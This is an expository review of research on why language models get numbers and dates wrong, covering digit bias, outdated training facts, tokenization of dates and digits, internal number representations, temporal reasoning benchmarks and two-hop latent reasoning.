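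To test this, they built seven sets of more than 1,000 problems each, covering addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating functions, whole-number roots, linear equations and number sequences. They chose the problems so that each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers. A model with no preference for particular digits should therefore produce each one about 10% of the time.

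All six open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, produced too many small digits. For Mistral-7B, the share of 1s was often above 12%, and it reached 21.6% on roots. The preference was stronger in wrong answers, where the first digit Mistral-7B got wrong roughly followed Benford's law.

Some of the errors were simple. One model miscopied 1026 as 1126 while solving an equation. Another correctly reduced a problem to 366*k* = 5856, then gave *k* as 161 instead of 16.

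#### Looking for the source inside the model

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Shao and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate state into token probabilities as if it were the final one. The preference for small digits mostly appeared in the last few layers, where it followed the feed-forward network's output much more closely than attention's.

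They next measured which digits individual units, or neurons, in the feed-forward networks favoured. For each neuron, they ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the neuron promoted it. A neuron's selectivity for a digit was

$$\text{selectivity for digit } d = \frac{\text{sum of the ranks of all ten digits}}{\text{rank of digit } d}$$

If the ten ranks add up to 5,000 and the digit 1 is in tenth place, the neuron's selectivity for 1 is 500. Summed over all the neurons, these scores correlated at 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text. This result is not decisive, because it compares only about ten values, and any two lists that fall steadily from 1 to 9 will correlate strongly.

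Another limitation is that Olmo-Mix-1124 is the training text for OLMo, while the published neuron profiles are for Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral. This mismatch may not matter much for something as general as digit frequency, but it leaves the link between text and neurons as a correlation.

#### Switching off the neurons

The researchers then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits. These are the results for linear equations. The last column gives two figures because the main text and the appendix disagree:

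| Model | Share of 1s, before and after | Problems changed from wrong to right | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.2%, 13.0% | 0.8% | +0.5 or +0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.5%, 10.9% | 1.9% | +0.2 or 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9%, 14.1% | 5.1% | +0.7 or −0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.0%, 11.0% | 2.1% | +0.3 or +0.2 |

The neurons clearly influence how often some models write 1, but it is much less clear that they cause many wrong answers. The intervention corrected 5.1% of Qwen's answers, yet Qwen's accuracy barely changed, so it must have made about as many correct answers wrong. On roots, Mistral's share of 1s fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, almost exactly the right level, but its accuracy still fell slightly from 0.9%.

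Shao and colleagues see the corrected answers as evidence that digit bias causes errors, which is plausible in the copying example. But almost any disturbance to a model will correct some wrong answers. Switching off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would show how many corrections to expect from disturbance alone. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that digit frequencies in the training text cause the bias. To test this, they would have to change the digits in the text and train the model again.

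The problems also tested calculation rather than memory. A model that can't reliably recall a town's population might be more likely to give a figure starting with 1, but none of the seven sets tested this.

### Facts that change

When a fact changes, a model can give an outdated answer because the old fact appears more often in its training data. Suppose a port authority had one director for eleven years and a new one for the last six months before the training data end. If web pages mention the director at a steady rate, the old name will outnumber the new one by 22 to 1. If the change happened after the training cutoff, the new name won't appear in the data.

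Training only on recent web pages doesn't remove the old name. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied eight models, each trained on pages collected in a single year from 2017 to 2024. They point out that the year is when a page was collected, not when it was written, so each collection also contains much older material.

Outdated training text should cause more errors in entity facts and quantities than in fixed dates. The name of the current director, a town's population and a university's rank change over time, but a birth date or the date a director took office does not.

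In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated questions from databases that record when each fact was true, then checked both the model's answer and the dates in its explanation. A model might correctly name the current king of Sweden, for example, but give the wrong date for the start of his reign.

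On questions about current facts from Wikipedia, the eight models had these results:

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.7% | 34.1% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 26.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4 | 44.5% | 29.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.9% | 30.9% |
| Average | 56.9% | 35.2% |

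On average, about 38% of the correct answers lacked a correct date. This is one of the few results that compare a name and a date for the same fact, and it suggests that knowing who holds an office is often easier than knowing when they took it. It doesn't give separate error rates for names and dates, because the second column can never be higher than the first. The models are also fairly old, and a newer cutoff would improve some of their answers.

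When the researchers supplied the relevant database rows, along with some irrelevant ones, seven of the eight models instead scored higher on dates than on answers for questions with a single answer. GPT-4 scored 82.9% on dates and 61.7% on answers. These questions had more complicated time conditions, and a model could get half credit for one of two dates, so the figures are not directly comparable with those in the table. Still, they fit the earlier finding that dates are easy to copy from a text.

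When the models answered questions about countries from memory, their accuracy also varied with the period asked about, rising gradually from 1985 to 2010 with a marked jump in 1990–1995. All the models showed much the same pattern, which Kim and colleagues attribute to shared training data. This is plausible, but they did not count how much text covers each period.

Retrieval can correct a model's outdated knowledge, but it can also bring in text from the wrong period. Kim and colleagues asked models who led the host country during particular Olympic Games. Adding Wikipedia passages raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.3% to 89.9% but cut GPT-4's from 67.2% to 35.4%. The passages often covered the right subject but the wrong years.

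### Tracing an error back to the text

Most of the evidence so far concerns average accuracy. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) took individual errors and checked whether the training text contained the correct fact, the false one, or neither. The results varied greatly from task to task.

When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the correct one was usually in the text searched. Many of the 500 errors examined concerned senators whose Wikipedia article, with the right information, was in that text. More text might not have prevented these errors, which look more like the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues describe.

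Invented meetings between historical figures had a different origin. The researchers asked about meetings between people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and some models described a meeting anyway. The two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models were probably not repeating a false story. The question had implied that the two had met.

Software package names that models made up often appeared in their training data. This was true of 28 of 73 names (38%) for OLMo and 21 of 29 (72%) for Llama 3 70B. Some were private modules from someone's project, and others were packages that had once existed. A model that repeats one of these may have copied a real name into the wrong context.

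Finding a package name in a dataset doesn't prove that the model got it from there. The names included "my_class" and "your_module", which a model could easily make up and which almost any large collection of code would contain. Only OLMo's developers had published their training data, so Ravichander and colleagues searched substitute datasets for the other models. OLMo had the lowest match rate.

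The researchers did not trace dates and quantities separately, but one small sample suggests that some added dates have no obvious source. Of 50 errors in OLMo's summaries of news articles, 46% added information absent from the article, and about 30% of those additions, only about seven cases, concerned time. For each added fact they could search for, the researchers checked ten relevant training documents and found no support.

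Date errors would be difficult to trace to the training text even in a larger study. When a model confuses two of a person's dates, as GPT-4o did in *FactNet*, both dates are probably in that text, often in the same sentence. Finding them there would not explain why the model chose the wrong one.

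## Experiments on how numbers and dates are split into tokens

Errors in dates and numbers may come partly from rare facts in the training text and partly from the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Many tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. This works well for words but splits numbers inconsistently. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) describe a tokenizer that has a token for 710 but none for 711.

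Newer tokenizers mostly split numbers by a fixed rule. A single-digit tokenizer cuts 8302080 into 8, 3, 0, 2, 0, 8 and 0. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 groups digits in threes from the left, which gives 830, 208 and 0. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models and early Llama models use single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

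None of these rules takes account of where a month or a year ends. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, compared tokenizers on the string 10271606, which is 27 October 1606 with the month first:

| Tokenizer | Pieces | Ratio for this date | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal split | 10, 27, 1606 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo | 10, 27, 16, 06 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3 | 1027, 16, 06 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
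| Llama 3, GPT-4o | 102, 716, 06 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek | Eight single digits | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2, Phi | An extra token, then eight single digits | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The last two columns give the date fragmentation ratio, which measures how far a tokenizer departs from the ideal split:

$$F = 0.10\,s + 0.10\,d + 0.05\,(N - N_b) + 0.30\,\theta$$

Here *s* is 1 if the tokenizer breaks up the year, month or day, and *d* is 1 if it loses the separators, such as slashes. *N* is the number of tokens and *N*<sub>b</sub> is the number in the ideal split. θ is 0 when the two sets of tokens are identical and 1 when they have none in common. Llama 3 breaks up the parts of the date, which adds 0.10. The date has no separators to lose, and Llama 3 produces three tokens, the same number as the ideal split, so these two terms add nothing. None of its tokens match those in the ideal split,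 which adds 0.30 and brings the ratio to 0.40.

The ratio is a rough measure, so small differences in it mean very little. Some reported scores don't match the formula, which gives 0.65 rather than 0.55 for eight single digits and about 0.28 rather than 0.34 for OLMo's split, although the order of the tokenizers stays the same. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokenizer, so their ratios should be identical, but the paper reports 0.47 and 0.36 for dates before 2000.

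### Three tests with dates

Bhatia and colleagues next tested whether models with higher ratios make more mistakes. They took 1,050 questions from existing sets and rewrote the dates in several formats, which gave 6,500 examples in three tasks:

- In the passage task, the model had to use a date to find something in a text, such as which team Omid Namazi played for in 06/10/1990.
- In the format task, it had to decide whether two strings, such as 20251403 and March 14th 2025, were the same date.
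- In the arithmetic task, it had to add or subtract days, weeks or months. One question asked for the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025, and the grader accepted the answer for either 5 April or 4 May.

These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Average ratio | Passage | Format | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.15 | 32.1% | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.29 | 53.2% | 95.7% | 56.7% |
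| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 26.2% | 90.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 39.6% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.55 | 47.6% | 94.6% | 51.4% |

OLMo has the tidiest splits and the best arithmetic score, as the tokenization explanation predicts. But Llama 3.1 8B did worse than Qwen2.5 7B on all three tasks, although its ratio is about half of Qwen's. The models differ in their training as well as their tokenizers, so comparing them is a weak test of that explanation.

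Every model did well on the format task, although it should be the most sensitive to tokenization because the two date strings usually have quite different tokens. Even the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored 89%. Some of this accuracy may come from a tendency to answer yes, since the researchers describe the task mainly as recognising matching dates, with some non-matching pairs added.

#### Uncommon dates

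Comparing periods within one model is a better test because the model's training and size stay the same. This table compares dates from 2010–2025 with later ones. The GPT-4o-mini row uses the ratio for GPT-4o.

| Model | Ratio, 2010–2025 | Ratio, after 2025 | Accuracy, 2010–2025 | Accuracy, after 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.30 | 50.5% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.30 | 70.5% | 58.2% |
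| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.49 | 0.58 | 67.2% | 55.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.07 | 0.25 | 73.6% | 43.5% |

OLMo's ratio rose the most and its accuracy fell the most, but dates before 2000 don't show the same pattern, which weakens the evidence for tokenization as the cause. For those dates, the ratios for OLMo, GPT-4o and Qwen were all 0.08 to 0.10 higher than for 2010–2025, while OLMo's accuracy was 24 points lower and the other two models' only 8 or 9 points lower.

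A plausible alternative explanation is that models do worse on dates that are rare in training text, which contains far fewer dates in 2116 than in 2016. Llama's accuracy fell by almost 8 points on dates after 2025, although its ratio hardly changed. Qwen's tokenizer splits both 2016 and 2116 into four single digits, so the year alone can't make its splits any worse.

The paper probably mislabels its accuracies by period. It presents them as results for the passage task, but GPT-4o-mini's lowest accuracy for any period (58.2%) is higher than its overall score on that task (53.2%). The figures perhaps cover all three tasks.

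The comparison of date formats, in which models appear to do much better when dates have slashes or dashes, is even less reliable. Phi's scores on the three formats without separators are 39.15%, 41.68% and 43.00%, exactly the scores the paper gives elsewhere for Qwen2.5 0.5B on three periods. Five of the six scores in the Qwen row also match figures for other models or periods to two decimal places. Someone probably copied these scores by mistake, so I would not use this comparison as evidence.

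#### Putting the pieces back together

A model can combine the tokens of a date as it processes them. To find out where this happens, Bhatia and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from a model's internal values whether two differently formatted dates were the same. They recorded the first layer at which the probe was right at least 80% of the time.

For dates from 1600 to 2010, the smallest Qwen2.5 model reached this point halfway through its layers, while the 7-billion-parameter version reached it within the first seventh. The results were the same for dates after 2025. The larger model seems to recover the date in earlier layers.

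Dates from 2010 to 2025 were harder than expected, given that they are the most familiar. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 61% of its layers, and the smallest model never reached 80%. The researchers attribute this to uneven splitting of the "20" at the start of the year, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with a tokenizer that splits every digit separately.

The choice of dates may explain it better. Two random dates between 1600 and 2010 almost never fall in the same year, so a probe can distinguish them by year alone. Between 2010 and 2025, every year starts with 20 and one in 16 random pairs shares a year. So the early success on older dates may show only that the larger model quickly makes the year available, rather than the whole date.

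### The same test in five languages

In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked whether tokenization or the model's internal representation of time matters more for temporal reasoning. They translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and wrote the dates in four formats per language, including the Islamic (Hijri) and Chinese lunar calendars, for a total of 15,000 questions. Native speakers checked the translations, and the models had to answer without written reasoning.

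The researchers also fitted the weights in the fragmentation ratio to human judgments of how badly a tokenizer had broken up a date. The new ratio matches those judgments well, but a split that looks bad to a person is not necessarily hard for a model.

These are the correlations between fragmentation and accuracy. A figure near −1 means accuracy falls steadily as fragmentation rises, and a figure near 0 means no clear link.

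| Language | Web text available | Date arithmetic | Time zones | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 GB | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.06 |
| German | 66 GB | Weak | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 47 GB | Weak | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| Arabic | 28 GB | −0.89 | −0.54 | −0.29 |
| Hausa | 0.3 GB | −0.97 | −0.74 | −0.58 |

To assess how the model represents time, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could read years, months and days from its internal values. A high score means the model places, say, 1990 to 2024 roughly in order along a line. This score correlated strongly with accuracy in English (0.77) and Chinese (0.75), moderately in German (0.44) and Arabic (0.34), and hardly at all in Hausa (0.10).

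A regression on 285,000 answers showed the same division between languages. In Arabic and Hausa, fragmentation predicted errors better than the representation of time did, with a coefficient of −0.126. In the other three languages, the representation of time was the better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.087 compared with 0.009 for fragmentation.

These results seriously weaken the general claim that tokenization causes date errors. Models often get English, German and Chinese dates right however the tokenizer splits them, so a bad split is not enough to cause an error. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models learn to join pieces that appear often in training. If so, tokenization causes errors mainly when the pieces are rare in the training data.

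Even in Arabic and Hausa, tokenization may not be the cause. Byte pair encoding gives common strings their own tokens and splits rare ones into pieces. Gemma 3 splits the Hausa month "Oktoba" into O, kt and oba because the word was rare in the text used to build the tokenizer. It was probably rare in the model's training text too, so the model may not have learned the word well.

Fragmentation also can't explain the gap between the two extremes, English and Hausa. For every model listed, ordinary Hausa dates have a lower average ratio than English ones (for example, 0.12 against 0.34 for Llama 3). Yet most models did much worse in Hausa. Qwen 3 4B, for example, scored 54.7% in English and 9.0% in Hausa.

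The rarer calendars have a similar confound. Llama 3's average ratio is 0.60 for Chinese lunar dates and 0.16 for ordinary Chinese dates. But working with lunar dates also requires knowledge of how the lunar calendar works, which even perfect tokenization would not supply.

The two language groups are also coarse. Arabic counts as low-resource although it has 28 GB of text, over half as much as Chinese and about 90 times as much as Hausa. The low-resource group has only two languages, so the pattern needs testing on others.

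### Why grouping digits from the left disrupts addition

Arithmetic provides much stronger evidence, because researchers can change the tokens while keeping the model and the problem the same. Singh and Strouse did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by adding commas, which force the tokenizer to group digits from the right:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
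| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Sum | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

On the right, the columns line up, so adding the tokens in each column gives the tokens of the answer, 11, 831 and 536.

On the left, the answer's tokens don't line up with those of the numbers being added. The last tokens add to 6. The middle ones add to 1,153, which leaves 153 and carries 1. The first ones add to 1,182, or 1,183 with the carry. Joined together, these results give 11831536, which the tokenizer splits into 118, 315 and 36. The answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added, so every group shifts by one place. The model has to work out 1,183, write only 118, and start the next token with the 3.

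GPT-3.5 answered 75.6% of such problems correctly with ordinary numbers and 97.8% with commas. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators such as # worked about as well, so the commas were not simply making the numbers look more familiar. Extra spaces and separators that kept the left-hand grouping did not help, so the benefit did not come from having more tokens to process.

The pattern of errors is even more convincing. When the sum was longer than both numbers being added, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% right with left-hand grouping. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit falls in the next token, like the 3 in the example. When the sum was as long as one of the numbers, both groupings worked about equally well.

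This no longer applies to addition. The gap was smaller in a later version of GPT-4. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models were excellent at addition and almost perfect at sorting numbers. Multiplication and division were still difficult without long written reasoning, which could take 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

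### Single digits and special encodings

When each digit has its own token, the grouping of digits can't shift. Kreitner and colleagues trained small models from scratch and found that those using single-digit tokens consistently performed better than those using tokens of up to three digits.

Single-digit tokens may also make the task easier to learn. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers, varying how the question and the answer were split into tokens independently of each other. Training succeeded quickly and reliably when the model wrote its answer digit by digit. It often went badly when the model had to produce the whole sum as one token, however the question was split.

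One argument is that the way an answer is split into tokens determines how much the model must work out at each step. A model that writes 578 as one token must work out all three digits at once, and if it writes 579 instead, the training signal does not identify which digit was wrong. A model that writes 5, 7 and 8 as separate tokens gets feedback on each digit.

The best training runs support this less clearly. Models that read single digits but wrote whole numbers reached 98.9% accuracy, about the same as those that did the reverse (98.6%). Only models that both read and wrote whole numbers did worse, at 85.3%. So the form of the answer seems to affect how reliably training succeeds more than it affects the best models' accuracy.

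The form of the question also mattered for GPT-3.5. Having the model first repeat the problem with its digits grouped from the right was much more effective than having it group the digits of its answer that way. The two findings are compatible because a three-digit sum with one token per number has no groups to misalign.

Tokenization is also easy to overlook in comparisons between models. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning, and only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers. Another 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens without pointing out the difference.

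#### One token for any number

Some researchers have tried to avoid splitting numbers altogether. Kreitner and colleagues compare three encodings that give every number a single token:

- xVal multiplies one learned vector by the value of the number. The model can handle only a narrow range of values, so large and small numbers lose precision.
- FoNE represents each digit as an angle, like a hand on a clock with ten hours. Addition becomes rotation: 7 is 252° and 5 is 180°, and together they make 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the 2 at the end of 12. Multiplication has no such shortcut.
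- BitTokens, their own method, uses the 64 binary digits with which computers normally store decimal numbers. A separate part of the model predicts these digits when it writes a number.

In small models, BitTokens were close to perfect on comparisons, addition, multiplication and division. Models using FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division, and those using xVal did poorly on everything. All the methods had trouble with exponents and standard deviations. Ordinary digit tokens were better than any of the special encodings for averages, probably because digit tokens let the model work out the answer in several steps.

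### How models represent numbers

The tokenizer seems to matter less once a model has processed a number. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, examined Llama 3 8B, which has tokens of up to three digits, and Mistral 7B, which uses single digits. They trained probes to decode each digit as a position on a circle. The probes recovered all the digits of a number with 91% accuracy in Llama and 92% in Mistral. A probe decoding the whole value from one circle was right less than 1% of the time.

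Llama therefore seems to separate a number into digits even when the number is a single token. Its mistakes fit this, as models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834 when the correct sum is 833. A grader that allows a 5% margin would accept 823, which is 1.2% too low, but reject 633, which is 24% too low, although each has one wrong digit.

To check whether Llama uses these digits, Levy and Geva changed one of them inside the model while it was repeating a number. The output changed exactly as intended 10–15% of the time and came close in about half the cases. The digits affect the answer, but the model probably also represents the number in other forms.

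Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, used a probe that combines many waves instead of one circle. The probe recovered the values of numbers in ordinary text with over 90% accuracy in most of the layers and models they tested. This is consistent with the earlier result, because waves of different lengths can together identify a value that no single wave can.

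In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe at the last token of a long number could recover the token before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, and the probe could barely recover the fifth token back. Llama 3 splits 10271606 into only three tokens, so a date in this format should be short enough for the model to represent as a whole, although the test used ordinary numbers rather than dates.

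Training text affects these representations too. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with the same tokenizer on altered versions of the same text. When they moved numbers into unrelated passages, a probe was much less accurate at identifying which numbers shared a last digit. When they replaced every number at random, the probe did no better than chance. Models apparently learn to represent numbers partly from the words and other numbers around them.

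### Which errors tokenization can explain

Experiments on addition give unusually direct evidence that tokenization causes errors, because changing the tokens changes the answer. A model that gets a sum wrong without commas gets it right when commas realign the digits. Its errors without commas tend to occur at exactly the position where the digit groups shift.

The models in *Date Fragments* did well at matching dates, although converting between date formats seemed like another likely weakness. This suggests that they can usually work around an awkward split in English. Errors on rare dates are harder to explain, because a date from 1606 may have unfamiliar tokens but also appears less often in training text, and the experiments did not separate these effects. A further experiment could write the same rare dates with and without separators and check whether the model's answers change. It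 would need a large set of dates and reliable scores.

A wrong birth year is a different kind of error. Suppose a model gives Helga Morrow's birth year as 1961 instead of 1951. Llama 3 would split 1951 into the tokens 195 and 1, and 1961 into 196 and 1, so the split does not favor the wrong year. If the model never learned the year or cannot recall it, a better tokenizer will not supply it.

GPT-4o's errors in *FactNet* fit this distinction. Its tokenizer splits both long numbers and dates, yet the model made fewer errors on quantities than on people and organisations. Tokenization is also a poor explanation for confusing someone's dates of birth and death, because both would normally have the same format and split into similar tokens.

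Tokenization could still affect recall in less direct ways. A model that learned a fact from text containing "6 October 1990" might fail to recall it when a question contains "06/10/1990". A year might also be harder to learn as several tokens than as one. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same invented biographies, with each year as one token for the first model and four for the second, and then asking both for the birth years. Kreitner and colleagues leave open whether BitTokens would help models memorise numerical facts.

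## Experiments on calculation: durations, comparisons and counts

Many of the numbers in a model's answers depend on other facts, as an age depends on two dates and a total on the items in a list. Unless the model has stored the final figure, errors in recalling those facts can combine with errors in calculation.

P. N. Bhagwati, the Indian chief justice from the SimpleQA Verified question, served from 12 July 1985 to 20 December 1986. His first full year ended on 12 July 1986. That left 19 days in July, then 31, 30, 31 and 30 days for August to November, and 20 in December, for a total of 161. His term therefore lasted 1 year and 161 days, or 1 year and 162 days if both the first and last days count. A model that answers 162 may have recalled the dates and done the arithmetic correctly.

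Recall errors compound as gaps in the training data do. If a model recalls each of two dates correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other, it gets both right 64% of the time. If it also subtracts correctly 90% of the time, the chance that both dates and the subtraction are right falls to about 58%. Two wrong dates can still give the right duration, for instance if both are a year late, but this should be rare.

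A comparison can be correct even when the dates behind it are slightly wrong. If a model dates one person's birth to 1921 instead of 1920, and another's to 1958 instead of 1960, it can still correctly identify who is older. Small error rates matter more for counts. To count the US states with a coast, a model has to classify 50 states. If it gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it classifies all 50 correctly only about 61% of the time.

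### Time problems with the facts supplied

One way to isolate calculation is to give the model every fact it needs, but it may still rely on memory if it recognises the names. *Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a list of Chelsea football coaches and their dates. Gemini Advanced correctly named the coach before Mauricio Pochettino, but failed when the names in the list were replaced with E1 to E5.

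They therefore wrote 2,800 questions about invented relations, such as which entity "was the R17 of E69" in 1932. Another 1,850 questions posed everyday problems with dates and times. They tested three models from 2023 and 2024, using GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4 for the invented relations:

| Task | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding when a relation started or ended | 90.3% | 89.4% | 93.1% |
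| Time zones | 74.0% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Adding or subtracting time | 58.6% | 76.3% | 71.1% |
| Counting events in a period | 29.7% | 61.4% | 59.1% |
| Listing events in order | 24.0% | 28.3% | 36.3% |
| Durations | 15.0% | 16.0% | 13.5% |

The models were good at finding a stated date but very bad at calculating the time between two dates. In one question, Stella was born on 16 December 1999 and William on 3 October 2000, and the model had to work out how old Stella was when William was 400 days old. The birthdays are 292 days apart, so the answer is 692 days. A model that leaves out 29 February 2000 gets 691.

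About 21% of GPT-4's wrong durations and 25% of Gemini's were within a day of the right answer. Counting these answers as correct would have roughly doubled both scores, to 34% and 35%, but most answers would still have been wrong. Some models also counted in the wrong direction, giving the time from 11 February to 11 October as four months, which is the time from October to the following February.

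Converting between time zones is much like converting units, except that the model adds or subtracts a fixed amount instead of multiplying. In one problem, a flight leaves at 11:08 UTC and lands in India at 19:23:20 local time, which is five and a half hours ahead of UTC. The landing time is 13:53:20 UTC, so the flight took 2 hours, 45 minutes and 20 seconds. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that models did well on such problems because the web has plenty of information about time zones. A fixed offset may also be easier to handle than months of different lengths.

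In the ordering task, models had to list everyone who had held a given relation, from earliest to latest. GPT-4 left out names about half the time, so it often failed because it hadn't found all the entries, whether or not it could sort them. Claude scored 45.7% across all the invented relations when the supplied facts were in random order and 73.6% when they were sorted by entity and start date. The arithmetic was the same in both cases, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding the right facts.

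#### Whether date arithmetic is one skill

*Test of Time* treats understanding the order of events and calculating with dates as separate skills. Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* by training six small open models on one kind of question and testing them on others. Accuracy rose by 7 to 23 points on the dataset used for training, but changed by −3.2 to +1.1 points on a different dataset that supposedly tested the same skill.

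GPT-4o also rated what each question demanded. Demands for background knowledge predicted the models' scores better than demands for quantitative or logical reasoning did. The training was short and the models had at most 12 billion parameters, so larger models might transfer more of what they learn. Still, a good score on one set of date problems is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

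### Known dates that models could not compare

Researchers can also separate recall from calculation by using facts that a model can definitely recall. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with five versions of each biography. The models could then give the birth date of almost every person. Allen-Zhu and Li next trained the models on questions about some of these people, such as whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, and tested them on the rest.

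In some runs, the model wrote down the relevant fact before answering, for example "October" and then "Yes". These are the results after training on questions about 25,000 people:

| Question | Guessing | Answer only | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was A born in an even month? | 50.0% | 86.4% | 98.6% |
| Was A born in a later month than B? | 54.2% | 75.6% | 96.7% |
| Did A study a "luckier" subject than B? | 50.5% | 52.2% | 96.4% |
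| How much luckier was A's subject? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 89.1% |

The "luckiness" of a subject was an arbitrary score from 0 to 99, which the model had to learn from the questions. The last column shows that it could learn these scores when it wrote the subjects down, but without that step it hardly did better than guessing. The results for months were better, but 25,000 people is a very large number of examples for learning which of 12 months are even. Practice at writing the facts down also did little to help the models answer directly.

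Some models even had trouble giving part of a date. A model that could give "October 2, 1996" might fail when asked only for the year. The biographies always put the year last, so the model apparently had to write the month and day first. A year-only question is therefore not always easier than a full-date question, although most scoring schemes treat it as easier.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar weakness in GPT-4. It could give the birth dates of the celebrities they tested 99% of the time, but when asked to compare two of these dates directly, it was right only 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. The researchers suggest that the training data contained fewer examples for the earlier decade. The narrower range also puts the birth dates closer together, which would make comparison harder for a model relying on a rough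 estimate of when each person lived, but not for one comparing the actual dates.

#### Why writing a fact down helps

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside a small eight-layer transformer. They trained it on invented facts of the form "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", along with some two-step questions that went straight from A to C. The model had usually found B by the fifth layer. The later layers then had to use B to look up C, but they could do this only if the fact linking B to C had served as the second step of a question in training. For facts the model had seen only on their own, the later layers had learned only to output an answer that the earlier layers had already found.

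This offers a good explanation of why written steps help. When a model writes B, that word becomes part of its input and passes through the lower layers again, where the model can look up C as usual. Zhang and colleagues got a similar benefit without written steps by running the model's internal values through the same layers twice.

That fix may not carry over easily to real language models, which learn to predict every token of their training text. Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models this way in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They found that standard and looped models answered almost no two-step questions whose middle entity had never appeared in a two-step example. Their design did better at first, but its accuracy later declined even though it could still recall both facts.

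Experiments with invented facts may make models look worse than they are. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in later training, but could when one was real.

### What newer models can do without written steps

Smaller models still struggle to combine facts, even when the prompt contains them. Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and had not been trained as assistants. They were at least 99% accurate when the text stated the year directly. When they had to combine a birth year with a statement, most scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the best reached about 50%.

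Greenblatt (2026) found in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* that the leading commercial models are much better at this. One two-step question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right without writing out any reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini's accuracy fell to 34% on three-step questions.

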